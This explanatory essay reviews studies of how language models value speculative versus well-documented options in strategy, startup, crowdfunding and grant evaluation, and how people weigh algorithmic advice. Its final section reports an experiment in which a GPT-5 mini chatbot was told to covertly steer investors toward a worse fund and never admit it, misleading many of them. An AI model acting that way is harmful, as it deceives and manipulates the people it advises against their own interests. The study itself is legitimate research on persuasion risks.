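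A language model can recommend one strategy almost every time even if only a modest majority of its training text favors that strategy. Many systems use a setting called temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "long-term" a probability of 70% and "short-term" 30%. At T = 0.5, it would answer "long-term" 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84% of the time. At T close to 0, it would do so almost every time.

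The best evidence for the role of frequency comes from puzzles. *Mean Articulation Machines* describes a 2023 study by McCoy and others, who asked models to decode text in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models did much better with a shift of 13, which is common online, than with a shift of 2 or 8. The rule is the same in each case, so the comparison separates frequency from difficulty. However, the study measured accuracy in older models and provides little evidence about which strategy a model will prefer. A direct test would be to train two small models on text that differed only in how often it praised a strategy, then compare their advice.

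Models from different companies may recommend similar strategies because they learn from much of the same text. But the companies also use similar methods of preference training, so agreement alone cannot show which stage of training is responsible. ChatGPT's lean towards exploration is harder to explain by shared text, and may come from its later training or from the order in which the options were presented.

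*Mean Articulation Machines* predicts that this averaging will produce safe, conventional strategies and discourage bold ones. The business experiment only partly fits that prediction. The models favoured conventional answers, but these included differentiation and a long-term outlook, which are not especially safe. If most management writing urges companies to be bold, averaging it would produce bold advice.

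Preference training could have a different effect. Kong and colleagues argue that it rewards confident, specific answers more than admissions of ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 0.25 points, guessing scores better only when the chance of being right is above 20%.

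This could favor legible options, because it is easier to write confidently about a project with a track record. But a model can also write confidently about a speculative project by inventing a figure for it. The theory also has trouble explaining why models tend to recommend both options, which avoids a specific answer. Raters might like that answer because it seems balanced, but a theory that predicts both decisive and evasive advice predicts little. Kong and colleagues support their argument with other researchers' work on overconfidence, and none of their evidence isolates the effect of preference training on strategic choices.

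A third proposal is that alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and avoid harm, also makes them more cautious about risk. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's choices before and after the training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) used this design for hiring decisions. It compared ten models that had only learned to predict text with versions of the same models that were further trained to follow instructions. The further training increased the influence of applicants' race, gender, and disability on the decisions.

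The same ten pairs could choose between gambles, or between options A and B. A difference would show that the later training matters, but not which part of it, because that training usually combines example answers with preference training. The proposal is that ordinary alignment training changes a model's attitude to risk by accident. Buchanan and Foster's success in training models towards a chosen attitude to risk makes this plausible, but they changed it deliberately.

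### Could a model recommend the iPhone?

*Mean Articulation Machines* also argues that language models with the current architecture will never make strategic breakthroughs, because a breakthrough contradicts what most people have written. Its main business example is the first iPhone, which Apple launched in 2007. Phone makers then expected a smartphone to have physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a plastic screen, a lightweight operating system and a 3G connection. Apple rejected all five. According to the article, a model trained on everything available in 2006 would have suggested an improved BlackBerry.

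The article argues that telling a model to ignore conventional wisdom is not enough, because the user would still need to know which conventions to reject, and in what way. This is a good point about judgement but a weaker one about generating ideas. Keeping or rejecting each of five conventions gives only 32 combinations, which a model could list in a few seconds. Someone would then have to work out which of the 32 phones would sell. The example also relies on hindsight, because many products that defied convention failed, and a cautious adviser would have been right about those.

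Nobody can check a strategy in advance, so a bold mistake can look much like a breakthrough. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the Strategy Science special issue that includes *Mean Articulation Machines*, puts more weight on this difficulty than on architecture. The editors expect AI to enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. They also discuss what AI could do as its capabilities develop, which leaves open a possibility that *Mean Articulation Machines* rules out for current designs. If the editors are right about measurement, companies will first trust AI with legible decisions, whatever strategies the models tend to recommend.

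Models may also be more useful for finding options than for choosing between them. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared how well people and GPT-4 matched a business problem to a similar case. GPT-4 found many of the valid matches but also accepted false ones that were similar only on the surface. People made fewer false matches but missed more valid ones. The study recommends treating a model's suggestions as candidates for people to filter, especially before a large, irreversible investment. People would then consider more speculative ideas, but they might have a legibility bias of their own when filtering them.

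Current models also seem better at recommending that a company differentiate itself than at working out how. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarises recent benchmarks in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to respond to competitors or find a distinctive position. Competing companies that ask similar models for advice may all receive the same suggestion for standing out.

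## How language models rate novel ventures and research proposals

Start-ups and research proposals are more concrete than the strategies in those experiments, and some now have known outcomes, so researchers can compare a model's ratings with what happened. They have mostly checked whether the model ranks options correctly, but a model can rank options well overall and still underrate speculative ones.

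### The right order with the wrong values

Suppose a company has eight proposals whose true expected values are known. Two models estimate those values, in millions of dollars.

| Project | Type | True value | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery chemistry | Speculative | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| Plant refit | Legible | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| New polymer | Speculative | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Routing software | Legible | 8 | 8 | 9 |
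| Gene screen | Speculative | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Supplier switch | Legible | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Soil sensor | Speculative | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Invoice tool | Legible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The eight projects form 28 pairs. Model X orders 26 of them correctly (93%), although it values every speculative project at half its worth. Both of its mistakes put a legible project above a better speculative one. Model Y orders only 23 pairs correctly (82%), but its errors go in both directions, and its totals for the speculative projects and for the legible projects are both correct. If the company funds every project valued at more than $10M, it wrongly rejects the polymer when it uses model X's estimates and makes every decision correctly when it uses model Y's.

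Ranking accuracy is even less informative when all the options are speculative. Model X would rank the four speculative projects perfectly, because halving every estimate doesn't change their order. To detect the bias, a researcher has to compare the estimates themselves with outcomes or include legible options in the ranking.

### Forecasting crowdfunding campaigns

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models' predictions about 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had all launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise, so the models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out its name and the money raised so far.

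Nineteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, then predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more money, with each pair shown in both orders. Each model's ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won. The same comparisons were divided among 346 managers, who made about three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, so that they could not consult an AI.

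The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. The best human, an investor, had a rank correlation of 0.45. Csaszar and colleagues report that this investor ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly in their summary but 67% in their detailed results, and the higher figure fits better with the correlation. The managers' combined ranking ordered 56% of pairs correctly. Gemini's rank correlation was clearly higher than the managers', but its lead over the best investor could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.063).

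Accuracy across all pairs gives the same weight to misordering two failures as to missing a success, so the researchers also compared the money raised by each evaluator's top five picks with the total raised by the actual top five. Several models' picks raised over 83% of that total, compared with 50% for the best investor's. But the managers' picks raised 85%, even though the managers ranked the projects poorly overall.

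This result is possible because two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the top-five total. A selection that included both scored at least 78%, and one that missed either could score no more than about 66%. The best models found these rare big successes, which counts against a general tendency to overlook them, but the evidence is limited to two products.

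The task may also have been fairly easy for anyone who knew what sells on Kickstarter. Thirteen of the projects were physical products, and the other 17 were apps, websites or other software. A rule that ranks every physical product above every software project, and picks at random between two projects of the same kind, would have ordered about 69% of the pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor did. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but a model trained on a lot of writing about crowdfunding could have learned it beforehand.

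The models were forecasting a legible, near-term outcome, the money each campaign would raise. They made their forecasts around 1 November 2025, and the last campaign closed on 29 November. Money raised in those weeks shows how many people liked a pitch enough to pay, but not whether the product will ever arrive or the company will make a profit. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that a task with quick feedback and standardised information may suit models better than, say, predicting the success of a novel business model in an emerging industry. Because all 30 options were new ventures, the test also could not show whether a model undervalues new ventures in general.

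### Picking founders who succeed

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests models' predictions against business outcomes that took years to arrive. It contains 9,000 profiles of founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as successful if the company went public or was bought at a valuation above $500M, or raised more than $500M. The unsuccessful founders raised between $100,000 and $4M at the start but had no exit or substantial further funding within eight years. Models predicted success or failure from an anonymised summary of each founder's education, jobs and sales of earlier companies.

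The table covers five of the nine models. Its last column can be calculated from the other two columns and the 9% success rate of founders in the dataset.

| Model | Picks that succeeded | Successes found | Founders picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 49% |

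Six of the nine models picked too few founders (fewer than 9%), but the other three picked at least a quarter, so the models do not all seem to be tilted against long shots. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to a founder with a speculative company, although these models are now old.

Whether GPT-5 was too cautious depends on how much a success pays. Suppose each investment costs $1M and each success returns $12M. Backing GPT-5's picks (about 65 founders) would earn a profit of about $350M. Backing Gemini 2.5 Flash's picks (about 4,440 founders) would earn about $2.3B, and backing all 9,000 founders would earn $720M. If each success returned only $5M, GPT-5's picks would still earn about $110M, while Gemini's would lose about $1.6B. A small fund should probably prefer GPT-5's picks in either case because it cannot afford thousands of investments.

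Chen and colleagues rank the models by a score that gives precision (the share of picks that succeed) more weight than recall (the share of successes that are picked), because they argue that backing a failure costs an investor more than missing a success. In the $12M example, however, a failure costs $1M and a missed success costs $11M in lost profit. Tuning a model to this score could make it more cautious than a well-funded investor would want.

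GPT-4o's picks succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder in the dataset, compared with 2.9 times for leading venture capital firms in the real market. The researchers warn that the comparison may not hold in practice, where only 1.9% of founders succeed.

A yes-or-no prediction combines the model's ranking with its cut-off, so a model that ranks founders well can still look poor if it rarely answers yes. *DIALECTIC* (2026) describes a start-up evaluator that avoids this problem by ranking all the start-ups and letting the investor choose the cut-off. Its precision was comparable to that of human investors. An investor who wants more long shots can lower the cut-off, but this won't help one that the system has ranked below weaker, better-documented companies.

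### A screening tool that only lowers scores

Some developers deliberately penalise poorly documented claims. In *DealsFlow*, Tang and Carson (2026) describe a tool that a British early-stage fund uses to screen applications. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reads the pitch and the results of a web search, then rates the company out of 100 in six categories, and ordinary code combines the ratings into a weighted average. If the model finds no outside support in one of the four factual categories, such as market size or customer demand, the code caps that rating at 78 for an early-stage company and 60 for a more mature one. The same model then reviews the ratings as a sceptic, and the code accepts only reductions, of up to 20 points per category.

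Suppose the model rates two mature companies at 90 in every category, and the sceptic has no objection to either. If outside evidence supports all of one company's claims and none of the other's, their final scores are 90 and 70. For early-stage companies, the final scores would be 90 and 82. The penalty is reasonable if unsupported claims in a pitch are less likely to be true, as they probably are. It becomes legibility bias if it is larger than the missing evidence justifies.

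Tang and Carson tested the tool on 142 of the fund's investments that were at least three years old. The final scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the investments' returns, compared with 0.38 for the model's ratings without the caps and the sceptic. These controls lowered the average score by 4.8 points (from 67.5 to 62.7) for companies that the fund later wrote off, and by 2.6 points (from 79.8 to 77.2) for companies that more than doubled in value. The sceptic accounted for most of the improvement, and the caps added little. Tang and Carson did not test a sceptic that could also raise scores, so a second reading of any kind might have done as well.

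Hindsight may explain part of the result. The searches had no date limit, and the model's training data ran until May 2026, after most of the outcomes. The successes had outside support in 64% of their factual categories, compared with 38% for the write-offs. Some of that support may have existed when the companies applied, but successful companies also attract press coverage later. If the future successes were obscure when they applied, the caps could have hurt them more than the test suggests.

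In a separate check of 20 new applications, reviewers looked at 32 categories that the tool had labelled as lacking outside support. For seven of them, the tool had missed a source that could have provided that support. A company can therefore lose points because the tool searched poorly.

The test cannot show how many good companies the tool would reject, because the fund had already chosen to back all 142. Human managers overlook wrongly rejected projects because of the same gap in the evidence. Tang and Carson recommend that people review a sample of automatic rejections, which would at least show what kinds of company the tool turns away.

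In *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), most of the models that analysed shares had the usual preference for large companies, but most also preferred contrarian views of a company. An AI adviser could therefore favour both well-documented subjects and bold arguments about them.

### Research ideas that sound new

Models may overrate research ideas that sound speculative. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B generate 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half with papers published before June 2023 as input and half without. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the ideas from 1 to 10. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches, and scored each idea on the citations and publication venue of its most successful match, or zero if it had no match.

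The judge gave the two groups almost the same overall rating, 7.44 for the ideas based on papers and 7.40 for the others, but the first group later scored 0.297 and the second 0.119. Among the ideas based on papers, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation of −0.29), while those it rated as more feasible tended to score higher (0.25). Neither pattern was statistically significant in the other group.

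Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that sound novel. One vague proposal for a game-theoretic framework received 8 out of 10 but matched no later paper. A more technical idea for making image generators work in stages received 7.33 and resembled a paper that was later cited 53 times.

An idea can be new and still fail, so the negative correlation with novelty doesn't by itself show that the judge was wrong. The judge's ratings of expected impact are better evidence, since impact is closer to what Jiang measured. Among the ideas based on papers, those ratings also correlated negatively with the later scores (−0.22). On this measure, a judge that gave more weight to feasibility, one of the things that makes an option legible, would have done better.

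However, the measure favours legible ideas. A match at a leading conference earns 0.4 points, while the citation part is scaled against the most-cited paper in the pool and so adds little for most papers. The median score for ideas based on papers was 0.403, nearly all of which could come from the conference bonus. The score therefore mostly reflects whether an idea resembled a paper that a leading conference accepted within 30 months. An original idea that nobody had pursued by then would score zero, and Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. The training data of the model that generated the ideas also ran until December 2023, so it might have included some of the papers from the first six months.

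Other evidence suggests that models tend to overrate novelty. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), several leading models rated the novelty of research ideas by comparing them with related papers. They mostly gave middling or fairly high ratings, and none correctly identified any idea in the lowest category. If a model rates almost every idea as at least somewhat novel, its praise of a speculative proposal carries little information.

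*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents built and tested methods for seven research competitions. The methods' novelty ratings had almost no correlation with their measured performance (−0.06). In another study the paper reviews, more than 100 researchers compared ideas blind and rated those from AI as more novel than those from people. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-generated ideas often weaken once implemented. People may therefore be drawn to novel-sounding ideas too, despite the bias against creativity that Mueller and colleagues found under uncertainty.

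Some evaluation methods favour well-documented ideas by construction. Zhang and colleagues discuss a benchmark that estimates the feasibility of each step in a research plan from the citations of related papers. They point out that a famous method may not suit the step or work with the rest of the plan. A plan based on an obscure but suitable method would receive a low score. Training a model on such scores could teach it legibility bias even if it had none.

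### Scoring published articles

The largest of these studies also found that novelty was associated with higher scores. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals for rigour, originality and significance. Each model scored each article five times, and Thelwall averaged the scores. He then split the articles at the median score and compared the words in the titles and abstracts of the two groups. The table shows the results for the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B.

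| Word or symbol | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| statistically | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| p | 20.1% | 28.3% |
| ± | 4.8% | 9.4% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |

About two-thirds of the articles that used "novel" scored in the top half, compared with fewer than three in ten of those that used "statistically". This pattern would be unlikely if the model rewarded numbers for their own sake.

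The words may instead reflect the articles' topics. Articles about viruses, genes and cells tended to score higher than those about patients, hospitals and surveys, whose abstracts often report p-values. The articles on viruses may have been better or more original, which was one of the criteria. Thelwall cannot separate quality from bias for GPT-OSS-120B alone. Human experts have shown some similar patterns, such as giving higher scores to articles written in the first person.

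The comparison between the models is more conclusive, because both had the same criteria but Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning research than GPT-OSS-120B did. At least one of them must therefore be biased on that topic. Similarly, *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) found that models apply substantially different standards when they judge creativity. A research funder could therefore change which fields it favours just by switching models.

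A researcher could test the effect of numbers more directly with a format swap test on real research, rewriting each abstract once with exact figures and once with verbal descriptions of the same results, plus a key. The test would still cover only finished work, whereas a funder has to judge work that nobody has done yet.

### Scoring grant proposals

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 2,267 proposals to British research councils in the social sciences, engineering and physical sciences. The models received only the vision and approach sections. Gemma 3 27B did best, averaging a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' mean scores. If those mean scores were correct, the model would pick the better of two proposals 57% to 61% of the time.

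This is only a little better than guessing, but reviewers also disagree with each other. The average correlation between two reviewers was 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and a single reviewer. The model agreed even less with the panel members who assessed the shortlisted proposals.

The model's scores were also higher and closer together than the reviewers'. In one engineering call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the model's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A funder that applied the reviewers' pass mark to the model's scores could pass many weak proposals. If it raised the pass mark, a small difference in score could decide whether an unusual proposal passed. Thelwall and colleagues therefore use the model's scores only to rank proposals.

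They suggest that models might help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection, as one Spanish foundation already does with fast human checks. But they warn that human experts may be more open to proposals about an emerging problem, such as a new virus. If models entirely replaced those experts, research might respond more slowly to new challenges. This is a conjecture, since the study did not compare scores for emerging and established topics.

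Language models may plausibly underrate proposals on new problems, because a new problem has few papers and no track record, and the training data may contain nothing about it. GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to published articles about viruses, which is some evidence against this concern, but viruses are a familiar subject and most of the articles predate the model. A better test would use proposals on problems that arose after the model's training ended, and check whether the model ranks them lower, relative to proposals on older topics, than reviewers do. Reviewers may also undervalue new problems, so agreement with them would not prove that the model was fair.

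## When people follow advice from algorithms

A biased model can affect a company's decisions only if people act on its advice. Psychologists studied how people respond to formulas and statistical models long before chatbots existed, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people abandoned a good algorithm, and in others they preferred it to a human adviser. The differences between the experiments suggest which strategic questions people would trust an AI to answer.

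### Measuring influence

Many experiments on advice follow the same steps. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is the distance the participant moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 units of a product, an adviser forecasts 160, and the manager settles on 130. The weight on the advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the manager adopted it completely.

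According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), a person who receives advice from one randomly chosen individual should generally average it with their own estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested high quality.

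A difference of that size could change the choice between the earlier options A and B. Suppose a manager puts option B's chance of success at 12%, and a model that undervalues speculative projects puts it at 6%. If the manager gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.37, the final estimate is 9.8%, which is above the break-even point of 9.3%, so the manager still chooses B. If the manager thinks well of the model and gives its estimate a weight of 0.48, the final estimate falls to 9.1% and the manager chooses A.

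The measure does not show whether the advice was good, and it is unreliable when the first estimate is already close to the advice. A manager who moves from 158 to 160 after advice of 160 has a weight of 1, though the advice made almost no difference. When people choose between two options, there is no distance to measure, so researchers count how many choose each one.

### Losing faith after an error

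The best-known experiments on rejecting algorithms come from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In three of their five studies, participants played the part of a university admissions officer. They read facts about real MBA applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants saw how accurate their own practice forecasts were, some saw the model's results, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. (In one study, the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.)

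The model made many mistakes, but people's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error on the admissions task and 90% to 97% more on a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. The five studies had 2,367 participants, and in every study they would have earned more on average by choosing the model. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Most of those who saw both the human and the model results saw the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

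In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants made larger errors than the model, but their confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 without feedback and 2.47 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. They use the term "algorithm aversion" for the resulting tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a person, even when the algorithm performs as well or better.

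Strategic decisions rarely provide this kind of feedback. A company can check a sales forecast within a quarter, but it can't check an estimate for a six-year project until the project ends, or ever if it rejects the project. If people lose trust because they see mistakes, an AI adviser would lose credibility on legible options, where its mistakes come to light, and keep it on speculative ones.

### Preferring the algorithm

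Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice and changed only its label. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully say it came from either people or an algorithm. (In the last experiment in the table, the human label was "another participant".) The table shows how much weight people gave the advice under each label.

| Task | Participants | Algorithm label | Human label |
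|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight (university sample) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm every time, a tendency the researchers call algorithm appreciation. But when they asked 119 fellow academics to predict the results of the attraction experiment, the academics on average expected people to prefer human advice.

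These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. In another experiment, Logg's team borrowed the airline task and asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their pay, before they had seen anyone's results. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant, and by 66% when it was their own judgement. People therefore seem willing to rely on an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, but are more reluctant when the alternative is their own judgement, as it is for a manager with a favourite project.

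In the first weight-guessing experiment, participants who scored higher on a numeracy scale relied somewhat more on the algorithm's advice (a correlation of 0.21), but not on human advice. Chang and colleagues found that people comfortable with numbers also showed more quantification fixation, so the employees most drawn to numbers in a proposal could also be the most receptive to a model's advice about it.

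Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants. One question was the weight guess, and the others asked for the probability of events such as Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union by a certain date. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm, but the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

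Expertise may not be the whole explanation, since 67 of the professionals were men and they were older on average than the online group. The accuracy result also depends on only three events. One of them happened although the advice put its probability at 12%, so anyone who followed that advice did worse.

### Measurable questions and uncertain ones

The type of question also affects trust. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) call a task objective if it involves measurable facts and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. They ran online advertisements for advice from a person or from an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of viewers clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

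Money and romance differ in many ways, so another of their experiments, which used a single task, is more informative. All participants considered predicting the future value of a stock index, but some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. When participants also read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions, the two scores were much closer, at 0.40 and 0.36.

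This is similar to a format swap test, except that the researchers changed the description of the task and measured trust in the adviser. They found a similar result for dating. Boston University's summary of the research, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, describes an advertisement claiming that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose a partner. It drew more clicks for the algorithm than a neutral advertisement. A model could have the same effect by attaching a figure to a speculative project. If the figure makes the question look like a calculation, people may trust the answer more, even if the figure is a guess.

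*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, reports nine studies with 4,820 people on questions that nobody can answer precisely, such as next quarter's demand for a product. Participants were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, this happened even when participants recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

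Their explanation is that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. This could turn people against an algorithm. Suppose, for example, that the displeasure a miss causes is the square root of its size. On a predictable question, an algorithm always misses by 1, while a person misses by 0 half the time and by 6 the other half. The average displeasure is 1 for the algorithm and about 1.2 for the person, so people choose the algorithm. On an unpredictable question, the algorithm always misses by 9, while the person misses by 0 or 20 equally often. The average displeasure is now 3 for the algorithm and about 2.2 for the person, so people choose the person, even though the person's average miss is larger (10 versus 9).

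In a company, the same preference for a chance at a perfect forecast could help a speculative project. Its champion may forecast a payoff of exactly $200M, while a model gives a cautious figure that is closer on average but almost certain to be somewhat wrong. Someone with this preference would listen to the champion. People also tend to judge an algorithm against a target. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, participants stuck with human forecasts when they learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal, even though they believed it would beat their own forecasts.

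Difficulty alone does not stop people from following an algorithm's advice. The University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the number of people in a photograph. As the crowds grew and counting became harder, participants became more likely to follow the algorithm. But a crowd has an exact size, and most people expect computers to be good at counting. Forecasting next quarter's demand is different because no amount of computing power removes the uncertainty.

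### How the findings fit together

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to the paper, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person at the task and they see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a person. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations in favour of AI where both conditions held, and 0.50 in favour of people otherwise. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the person about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

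MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, but a person for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending a film, tasks that seem personal even though AI does them well. A separate group of coders judged how capable AI seemed in each context and how personal the task was, so the sorting depends on their judgments matching what the original participants thought.

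A strategic decision rarely calls for personal treatment as a diagnosis does, so trust in the advice probably depends on how capable people think the AI is. People who think AI is good at calculation may trust it to estimate the return on a plant refit but doubt its advice on a new branch of chemistry. This suggests that people will trust AI most on measurable questions and least on speculative ones. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it on corporate strategy.

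However, Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no systematic preference for answers from people. This may be because the participants judged the answers without having to act on them. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which describes another meta-analysis, reports that people generally prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but show no clear preference when they only evaluate it. The preference for human advice also weakens when a decision feels psychologically distant, for example because it has little personal relevance. If a payoff ten years away feels distant in the same way, executives could be more open to AI advice on speculative projects than the other results imply.

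### How unequal trust could change a choice

If people do trust AI more on measurable questions, its advice could favour legible options even when the model has no bias. Suppose a manager thinks that a legible project and a speculative one are each worth $2M. A well-calibrated model values the legible project at $4M and the speculative one at $5M. The manager gives the model a weight of 0.4 on the legible project and 0.2 on the speculative one, roughly the ratio in the stock-index experiment. The manager's final estimates are:

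Legible: 2 + 0.4 × (4 − 2) = 2.8

Speculative: 2 + 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 2.6

The manager picks the legible project, although the model rated the speculative one higher. With a weight of 0.4 on both, the speculative project would have come out ahead, at $3.2M compared with $2.8M. An experimenter who looked only at the manager's decisions would see a shift towards legibility and might wrongly attribute it to the model's recommendations.

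Unequal trust can also have the opposite effect. If the manager initially values both projects at $4M, and the model values the legible one at $2M and the speculative one at $1M, the same weights give final estimates of $3.2M and $3.4M. The manager then picks the speculative project against the model's advice. Low trust keeps people close to their first opinion, so the effect depends on whether they initially underrated or overrated the speculative option. Low trust also offers some protection against a biased model, because the manager gives less weight to the estimates that the bias distorts most.

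### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Research on chatbots' advice is newer, and the most careful experiment so far concerns a measurable question. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to set up a savings plan and choose between two funds that tracked the same invented share index. Each participant first fixed an amount x, between 15 and 100 units of experimental currency, to invest in each of six periods. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final pot. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%. The index multiplied both investments by the same factor, so the final values were proportional to:

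A: (x − 2) × 0.91

B: (x − 6) × 0.97

A and B pay the same at x ≈ 66.7. Whatever the index does, A pays more below that amount and B pays more above it. Someone who invests 100 per period gets about 2% less from A than from B. Attitudes to risk and delay don't affect which option is better, so the experiment has a known benchmark, which real strategic choices lack.

Some investors chose without advice, and 63.7% of them picked the better fund. Others chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. Some saw a neutral description of the chatbot, while others were told it was their bank's assistant. These latter investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. A third group took advice from a person who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. The table shows how many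 investors in each group picked the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund, it prevented about 65% of the mistakes that investors would have made without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, it misled about 46% of those who would have chosen correctly. Both figures assume that nobody moved against the advice. Human advisers had a smaller effect in both directions. In a smaller exploratory group, people who said they worked as financial advisers had more influence than the other human advisers, but still less than the chatbot.

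Knowing about the bank's interest did not protect investors, perhaps because they did not know which fund would trigger the bonus. A client warned that a model tends to underrate speculative projects would at least know which way to correct, but nobody tested such a warning here.

The chatbot's arguments did not show whether its advice was sound. GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbot, identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 trial runs with a neutral request, so it could argue for the worse fund despite being able to identify the better one. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that the chatbot was instructed to steer investors subtly and never admit to favouring a fund, and that most investors sent only one message. Greubel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot argued more persuasively than people did, based on average persuasiveness ratings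 of 6.2 out of 9 for the chatbot and 4.7 for people. However, GPT-5 mini also produced these ratings, which may be biased towards its own style.

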